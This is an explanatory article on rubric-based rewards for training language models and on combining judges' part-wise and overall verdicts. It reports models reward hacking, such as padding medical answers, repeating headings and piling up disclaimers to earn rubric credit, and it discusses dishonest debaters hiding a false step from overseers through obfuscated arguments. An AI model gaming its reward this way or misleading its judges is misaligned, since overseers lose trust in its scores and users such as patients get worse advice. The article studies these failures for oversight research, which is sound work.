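*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal but attributes it to aggregation. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical questions and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each individual question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

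They then changed the aggregation and left the wording of the criteria alone. One version grouped the criteria into a few sets, each of which counted only if all its criteria held. Another had the judge read the checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. Their own method, protocol-level rubrics, rewrites each group as a short description of what that phase of a consultation should achieve. Its reward is

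$$r = \frac{\sum_g W_g\, C_g}{\sum_g W_g}$$

Here $W_g$ is the combined weight of the criteria in group $g$, and $C_g$ is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Each description also ends with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". An answer that meets this condition fails the group, whatever else it contains. In practice, the judge reads the description and returns one verdict for the group.

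Grouping changes what the model gains from meeting one more criterion. Suppose the criteria for the right dose and the warfarin form a group with a weight of 2.0 out of 3.0, and the model meets the two independently. If it deals with the warfarin 30% of the time, raising its accuracy on the dose by ten percentage points adds 0.67 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.02 to the expected reward. If that rate is 90%, the same improvement adds 0.06. Under the plain sum, it would add 0.03 in both cases.

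The table shows the results for medicine, averaged over three runs of each trained version.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
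| Same criteria, grouped to hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Protocol-level rubrics plus the criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

For the model trained on the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. Its reply to the message "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The model trained on protocol-level rubrics met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

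Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either (25.3). The training data wasn't the cause, because a model trained to imitate good answers from the same collection, without any reward, scored 66.3, higher than the starting model.

### Where changing the sum did not help

The results differ by subject. To compare subjects, the researchers used four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. After training on the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

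In science, grouping the original criteria and giving one holistic score each recovered at most 3.2 points, while protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5. The science criteria require work such as a derivation, which a model can't satisfy by naming a term, so better aggregation had less undeserved credit to remove. However, protocol-level rubrics did slightly worse than the sum on a test of research questions (61.1 against 62.9), where users want a thorough list.

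The method reduces the incentive to add material but doesn't remove it. It still adds the groups' scores together, so a strong result in one group can offset a failure in another, and the answers are still three times as long as the starting model's. Two LLM judges that compared whole answers without a rubric disagreed about whether the method had improved on the starting model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model in 33% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 80%.

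No physicians graded the trained models' answers. On a set of answers that physicians had already labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure), but the gap was wider on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). All the tests used single replies, whereas a real consultation often starts with questions to the patient.

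### Weighing the two explanations

The medical results support both explanations. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 points, and adding one missing criterion to the plain sum recovered 8.2. Protocol-level rubrics with the added criterion recovered 17.1, leaving more than a third of the loss. The researchers point out that the added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so its effect may overstate how much of the loss came from an incomplete rubric. Still, the comparison shows that Mahmoud and colleagues missed part of the cause, because aggregation matters even when the rubric's wording stays fixed.

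A version that gave each group partial credit on a four-level scale reached 36.3, about the same as all-or-nothing credit, and the single holistic score did as well as either, so these results don't show that the conjunctive rule is the best one. The improvement came from no longer adding up separate scores for every criterion.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address the problem that some criteria deserve credit only if another one holds, as when an answer clearly explains a wrong dose. Their method, GEAR, uses a map of these dependencies, which a language model draws up for each rubric before training, and reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites are doubtful:

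$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $\hat{q}_j$ is the adjusted score of a prerequisite $j$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit kept if the prerequisite fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and zero if the criterion doesn't apply without the prerequisite. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for a clear explanation of the dose and 0.1 for the right dose, which is a strong prerequisite. The plain sum counts the explanation at 0.9, but GEAR reduces it to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

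The strict rule, which removes all credit for dependent criteria when their prerequisite fails, did worse here than the plain sum. Averaged across tests in medicine, writing and law, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4 after training on the sum, 64.0 with the strict rule and 72.6 with GEAR. Lv and colleagues attribute the strict rule's lower score to judge errors. If the judge gives a correct dose 0.4 and the cut-off is 0.5, the strict rule wrongly removes all credit for the explanation, while GEAR keeps 0.47. On 300 cases labelled by people, the strict rule kept only 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, and GEAR kept 65%. In the protocol-level study, joint grouping may have avoided this problem because the judge gave one verdict on the whole group, so a mistaken "no" on one criterion didn't automatically cancel the others.

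Rewording the rubric achieved a little over half of GEAR's gain. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria while keeping the plain sum raised the average for two models from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR with the original criteria reached 73.3. These scores measure how well answers satisfy rubrics, so they can't show whether a judge without a rubric would also have rated the answers higher.

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes bad answers that pass the rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch them. For a question about the capital of France, a rubric that checks only for "Paris" would pass an answer that puts Paris in Asia.

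### Changing the criteria during training

When the rubric is fixed, a model that finds a shortcut for satisfying "well organized" earns credit for it at every later training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They still graded all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable.

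In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored its answers. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on a hard version of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, every science answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

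Dropping half the criteria reduced the decline. Over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's average score was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it in medicine, and 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it in science. But the science score with dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak, and the peaks were similar with and without dropout. Stopping the ordinary medical run at step 240 would have given a slightly better result than letting the dropout run continue. Dropout is therefore mainly useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

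Rubrics often contain several versions of one requirement, which makes dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward clear structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and in the experiments it further raised the scores the stronger judge gave. Mahmoud's panel had graded by the training rubrics, but here the stronger judge used the benchmarks' own rubrics, which weren't used in training. A fall in the scores it gave can therefore also reflect something the training rubrics left out.

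### Saying less, or saying more of nothing

When a factual score is a plain average over claims, as in FActScore, a model can raise it by leaving out any claim it is unsure of or by adding claims that nobody would dispute.

The team behind SAFE, the checker that runs web searches, proposed a remedy for the first problem in 2024. Their measure, F1@K, combines precision with a form of recall. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, and a reader would want about $K$ facts, then

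$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

with a score of zero if no claim has support. The next table applies both measures to the ibuprofen answer, which has three true claims and one false assurance that the drugs don't interact, with $K$ set to 10.

| Answer | Plain average | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 43% |
| Without the false claim | 100% | 46% |
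| Only "Ibuprofen is a painkiller" | 100% | 18% |
| Original plus six trivial true claims | 90% | 90% |

F1@K removes the reward for saying almost nothing, but it greatly increases the reward for padding. Adding six statements such as "warfarin is a medicine" to a dangerous answer more than doubles its score.

CORE, the 2024 filter that selects unique and informative claims, addresses padding. If it removed all six trivial claims, the padded answer would return to 75% on the average and 43% on F1@10. The two remedies work best together, because with filtering alone a model could still score 100% by making one informative claim. Neither would catch the answer in the second row, which no longer contains false claims but still suggests ibuprofen, without a warning, to a patient on warfarin.

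### Length, style and self-preference in holistic judges

A model can learn what a holistic judge rewards, even though the judge has no list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues turned to rubrics partly because reward models trained on overall preferences tend to rely too much on length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who supplied the preferences.

A holistic reward didn't fix the length problem in the protocol-level study either. When the judge gave one score for the whole checklist, answers grew from 3,000 to 10,700 characters, almost as much as under the weighted sum. That judge still used a checklist, so the checklist may have caused part of the growth.

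Without a rubric, the verdict can depend heavily on the judge. In the same study, two judges compared the starting model's science answers with those of the model trained on the weighted sum. Excluding ties and pairs where the verdict changed with the order of the answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90%. The prompt named usefulness, relevance, fit to the user and unnecessary length, but let the judge weigh them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave the extra completeness more weight than the extra length. When it graded repetition and unhelpful material separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained model's answers that it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the starting model's. A model trained on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts would learn to write long answers, and one trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's might learn to write short ones. As with a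 rubric that leaves trade-offs open, nobody has specified which judge is right.

Style can also mislead holistic judges of reasoning. The small judge that Mahdavi and colleagues trained to grade proofs seems to have learned largely from style. If such a judge supplied the reward, a model could raise its score by copying the style of good proofs.

Self-preference adds another risk when the judge is related to the model in training. The bias affects rubric judges too, but in the tests described earlier it was strongest when judges chose between two whole answers. If the judge's verdicts are used as the reward, the bias could encourage the model to write like its judge and repeat mistakes the judge would also make.

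Holistic rewards can also carry too little information. In this kind of training, the model learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. When researchers in the protocol-level study merged all the criteria into a single pass-or-fail verdict, about two-thirds of the groups of answers received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. A score from 1 to 10 leaves more room for differences.

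### Which failures can an overseer see?

Errors by the training judge are the easiest to find, because a stronger judge can grade a sample of the same answers by the same rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word, so the team used it only for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing it:

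$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\bigl[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\bigr]$$

Each log-probability is averaged per token so that long answers don't dominate. The closer $\Delta$ is to zero, the more the model already writes as it would if given the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ and the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both stopped improving midway through training, while the training score kept rising until the end.

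Neither regrading by the training rubric nor this warning sign can reveal a gap in that rubric. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the training judge's score and the panel's score rose together, so a developer who looked only at those curves would have thought the training had succeeded. The damage appeared when judges graded without the rubric or by criteria not used in training.

A developer can see the change in length without using a judge, but could easily misread it. Lowering the maximum length would make the answers shorter but leave them about as inappropriate as before.

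Separate verdicts also show which criteria improved, which a single score cannot. An overseer can see from them that disclaimers improved almost three times as much as specific factual statements, and suspect that the model has found an easy way to get credit. If a holistic score rises from 6 to 8, the overseer has to experiment to find out why, for instance by lengthening or reformatting an answer and having the judge score it again.

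Edits of that kind can expose a weakness in any reward before training starts. In the test on 300 clinical cases, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points under the weighted sum, 0.8 when the same criteria had to hold jointly, 1.2 under the single holistic score and 2.2 under protocol-level rubrics. A model trained on any of the four could have dropped its most important advice while losing almost no reward.

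## How should people overseeing AI systems use the two verdicts?

When the two verdicts on an answer conflict, an overseer must choose between them. The choice depends partly on whether the overseer has to justify decisions to other people or mainly has to keep harmful answers from users.

### Answering for reasons or for results

Pettit argued that a group that must answer for its decisions should bind itself to the premises it accepts. The argument comes from republican political theory, which holds that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives arbitrarily. A state must tax and punish to govern, so its citizens must be able to learn its reasons and contest them. *Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma* (Dietrich, 2012) notes that people often take this argument as a case for the premise-based procedure.

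Suppose judges A, B and C vote only on whether the ibuprofen answer is safe, and they block it by two to one. If the chatbot's developer asks why, the panel as a whole has no reason to give, because a majority thinks the dose is right and a majority thinks the drugs don't clash. Pettit would say that this panel isn't "conversable", meaning that nobody can hold it to its reasons as they could a person. Its decision depends on which reasons have majority support and on how far those majorities overlap. The overlap isn't a reason that the developer could dispute, so Pettit thinks it shouldn't affect the decision.

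Each judge could answer separately, as members of a court do when they write their own opinions. Pettit objects that groups are often too large for this and that they outlive their members. Three LLM judges are few enough to question individually, but a company may replace one of them every few months.

The opposing view is that a body answerable for outcomes should follow the overall verdict. Pettit discussed a case that supports it, in which a court must grant a retrial if the evidence was inadmissible or the confession was forced. One judge finds the first fault, another finds the second, and the third finds neither. A majority rejects each ground, although two of the three judges think the appellant deserves a retrial. Pettit agreed that refusing one would be implausible, but thought that a group that decides by voting on premises could still grant it. The judges could revise a vote on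 one of the grounds, dismiss a ground only if they all reject it, or vote on the single proposition that at least one fault occurred. The last option concedes much to the opposing view, because voting on that proposition is voting on the conclusion.

Dietrich distinguishes procedures designed to be fair from procedures designed to reach correct verdicts. A filter that blocks dangerous medical advice is the second kind, and in the examples with two premises joined by "and", voting on the conclusion let fewer unsafe answers through. Pettit's argument is stronger when a company must explain a refusal to a customer or a regulator. It also gives a reason to have a program derive the verdict from the premises, because when an LLM judge gives an overall verdict and then writes a justification, the justification may not describe what produced the verdict.

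### Why overseers split work they can't judge whole

An overseer may be unable to give a reliable overall verdict. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a social science project. The agent makes many decisions along the way, and it might calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics, then write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper and its code as a whole.

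The overseer can ask narrower questions instead. *FormalJudge* (2026) does this with records of what AI agents did. A language model answers yes-or-no questions that each require only part of a record, and a formal logic program combines the answers.

Factored cognition is the idea that many workers can solve a hard problem by each answering a small part of it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described a way to train models using this idea, which researchers call iterated amplification. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger task and passes parts of it to the model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, and the process repeats with larger tasks.

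Splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out. Experts may still disagree about some parts, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats it as an open question which tasks can be split usefully.

Even a good split can produce too many parts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short for an AI system but impossibly long once every step is simple enough for a person to judge. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models therefore argue over an answer and examine only the parts they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program.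 One model defends the change, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

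### When nobody can find the false step

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a weakness they found by having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has identified. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and a judge who checks one small range will almost certainly find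 no factor in it.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check 20 at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the error and would have to check 950 steps to raise that to 95%. If a grader judged every step correctly, averaging its verdicts would give the argument a score of 99.9%. Under a rule that every step must hold, the argument would fail, but only if the grader found the false step.

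The judge can't reject every long argument that depends on all its steps, because many honest arguments have the same form. Whether the argument is honest or not, one debater says an error is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought debate could handle the RSA example, since a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the fast test. They saw no such difference in their physics examples. To side with the honest debater there, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they considered unreasonable.

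An overall verdict may reflect knowledge that the steps leave out. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many answers without being able to quickly write out an argument that a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from experience with similar cases, but an overseer without that experience can't easily tell an expert's intuition from a bluff.

Barnes and Christiano had a remedy for a simpler trick, in which every claim is true but together they mislead. They add a question to each round about which answer the claims support, so the honest debater can dispute the implication instead of having to attack a true claim. This adds a small holistic judgment to each round of premise-wise checking.

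### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes who has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the error, and gains more when the error is larger.

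Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the error the same way in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the error.

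An honest prover faces a different risk, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in the parts. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being judged wrongly, then

$$\Pr[\text{the main verdict changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

and a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument in which *k* true premises must all hold has a $\rho$ of *k*, because each premise adds its own chance of error. The rule "R if and only if P and Q" gives 2, and a list of 20 claims that must all be true gives 20.

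The proof that honesty is the prover's best strategy assumes that the prover can correctly answer every question in its own argument and has a stable way to split the claim. It also assumes that human verdicts in the last round are right. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones, so it loses usefulness but remains safe. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability.

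Li and colleagues simplified the protocol in October 2026. The prover now also states which subclaims are true. The opponent can either choose a subclaim to examine or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses. Suppose the prover claims that most papers in a field support a conclusion, when in fact most don't. If it says two-thirds support the conclusion, it must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive, so checking one of them at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If it says 50 out of 99 do, one misdescribed paper could reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

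The new guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. With a $\rho$ of 4 and three rounds of splitting, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 190 runs are enough for a 95% chance. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgments if each claim had 99 subclaims. But the protocol does no better than a random check on a chain of 1,024 steps that must all be correct. Halving the chain ten times gives a $\rho$ of 2 in each round, so the chance of reaching a single false step is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

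### What happened when people and models judged debates

These results are mathematical proofs, but experiments with real judges have been less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. About half started with a false belief about the subject.

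Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Groups that voted did better, rising from 43.1% to 62.5% with debate, and discussion among the judges added nothing. Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The debaters did not split claims into smaller ones, so the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments.

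*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why the results vary. Weaker models judged a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, with or without a critic. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than when they heard only the solver's defence. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing errors, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. One critique helped about as much as a full debate.

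Splitting a task for human overseers also has mixed effects. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini divided questions into subtasks, people answered those it was unsure of, and the model combined the answers. On questions where the model had been least confident, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for web research and 25 for reading long texts, but it didn't rise on three sets of tasks about detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI system in it was being deceptive. Every task set contributed at most about 30 questions, so the exact gains are uncertain.

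### Scoring the parts before the whole

Psychologists compared the two methods on human assessors long before LLM judges existed. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to have grant proposals rated criterion by criterion, saying that nobody had compared the methods on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore asked people at scientific conventions to rate talks either with one overall score or on five criteria. Raters who used the criteria agreed with each other more in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. A second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

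Combining five scores cancels some random error even if the criteria are poor, so agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) used a different test. People rated colleges on four qualities, either separately or in one overall score, and also compared colleges in pairs. The combined separate ratings matched these comparisons better than the overall scores did for a set of 10 colleges, but not for a set of 60. In a third study, with job applicants, separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between relevant and irrelevant information. In all three studies people still preferred to give one overall rating, possibly because that makes it easier to include considerations that shouldn't count.

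*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) recommends using both methods in a fixed order. In its mediating assessments protocol, decision-makers list the qualities that matter, score each one separately on the evidence, and discuss the overall decision only after scoring them all. They assess questions that could settle the decision on their own first, and a fact such as accounting fraud can end the process early.

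The protocol grew out of interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers' overall impressions had predicted recruits' success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, and a simple average of the scores predicted performance better than the old impressions. Combining the trait scores with an intuitive rating that interviewers gave afterward produced the best predictions. There is less evidence for the wider protocol. A venture capital firm that adopted it was pleased with several investments, but measurable effects would take years to appear.

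Kahneman and colleagues advise against combining the scores with fixed weights, because executives reject them and because the qualities being scored may interact. Without fixed weights, the final decision is harder to contest, since nobody can derive it from the scores. An overseer of LLM judges has another reason to depart from the Army's practice of scoring the parts before giving an overall verdict. Seeing the part scores first may make the overall verdict better informed, but also makes it more likely to agree with them. If the overseer wants to use disagreement as a warning, the overall verdict should come from a separate request that doesn't include the part scores.

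### What each policy would cost

Suppose a company grades 10,000 medical answers, of which 1,000 are unsafe. Its premise-wise grader passes 10% of the unsafe answers and rejects 20% of the safe ones. Its holistic grader passes 20% of the unsafe answers and rejects 10% of the safe ones. A pharmacist who reviews an answer is right 90% of the time. An unsafe answer that reaches a patient costs the company $1,000 on average, rejecting a safe answer costs $50, and a review costs $20. These figures are invented, and the next table assumes that the graders and the pharmacist make their errors independently.

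| Policy | Unsafe answers passed | Safe answers rejected | Reviews | Total cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-wise verdict alone | 100 | 1,800 | 0 | 190,000 |
| Holistic verdict alone | 200 | 900 | 0 | 245,000 |
| Reject if either grader rejects | 20 | 2,520 | 0 | 146,000 |
| Review every conflict | 46 | 414 | 2,600 | 118,700 |
| Review every answer | 100 | 900 | 10,000 | 345,000 |

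Having the pharmacist review only the conflicts is cheapest here. It is also more accurate than having the pharmacist review everything, because the pharmacist is wrong 10% of the time, while the two graders are wrong only 2.7% of the time when they agree. The veto lets through fewer unsafe answers than reviewing conflicts does, because the pharmacist mistakenly approves some that the veto would have blocked. The veto is cheaper if a needless rejection costs less than about $37, as it might if the chatbot only has to say "ask your pharmacist".

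A conflict shows that one of the graders is wrong, provided both applied the same standard. With these error rates, it doesn't make the answer more likely to be unsafe, because a tenth of the conflicts involve unsafe answers, the same share as in the whole set.

The advantage shrinks when the graders share blind spots, as LLM judges often do. In the extreme case, the holistic grader passes every unsafe answer that the premise-wise grader passes, and the premise-wise grader rejects every safe answer that the holistic grader rejects, while each grader's error rates stay the same. The veto then gives the same results as the premise-wise grader alone, at a cost of $190,000. Reviewing conflicts costs $179,500, passes 110 unsafe answers and rejects 990 safe ones. Only 1,000 answers produce a conflict, and 100 unsafe answers pass both graders, so they are not reviewed.

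To find such errors, the company would also have to check a random sample of the answers that both graders passed. The pharmacist in this example isn't accurate enough for that. In a sample of 300, about four answers would be unsafe, but the pharmacist would wrongly reject about 30 safe ones. The company would need a slower, more careful check, such as a review by several experts.

### Does a warning sign find the errors?

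Whether conflicts are worth reviewing depends on how often the graders err when they disagree compared with when they agree, and on whether the reviewer can judge more accurately than the graders. A company can measure both on a few hundred answers that experts have labelled. Two of the experiments described above tested low confidence, a related warning sign.

Xu and colleagues sent questions to human reviewers when GPT-5-mini was unsure of its answer. Accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor way to choose which questions needed a person. The reviewers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limits how much any method of choosing questions for these reviewers could have raised accuracy.

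Confidence was more informative for the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study. The judges' verdicts after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of the verdicts met that threshold, so an overseer who relied on it would have had to settle most questions some other way.

It may also be safer to show reviewers the answer and the evidence first, and the verdicts only after they have formed an opinion. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure of, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the 37.7% the model scored alone. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but only by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions,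 not by overruling mistaken ones. A reviewer who sees both graders' verdicts at the start may likewise just pick one.

The direction of the conflict then suggests where to look. If every premise passed but the overall verdict was "unsafe", the rubric may lack a criterion, such as one about kidney disease, or the answer may mislead by what it emphasizes. If a premise failed but the overall verdict was "safe", the failed claim may be trivial, or the checker may have rejected a true claim, a common error in long answers.

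The reviewer can correct the faulty premise verdict or add the missing criterion, then derive the conclusion again. Pettit allowed a group to revise its premises in this way when the conclusion they led to seemed wrong. The company can then use the overall verdict to prompt a correction and still give the developer or the patient reasons that support its decision.
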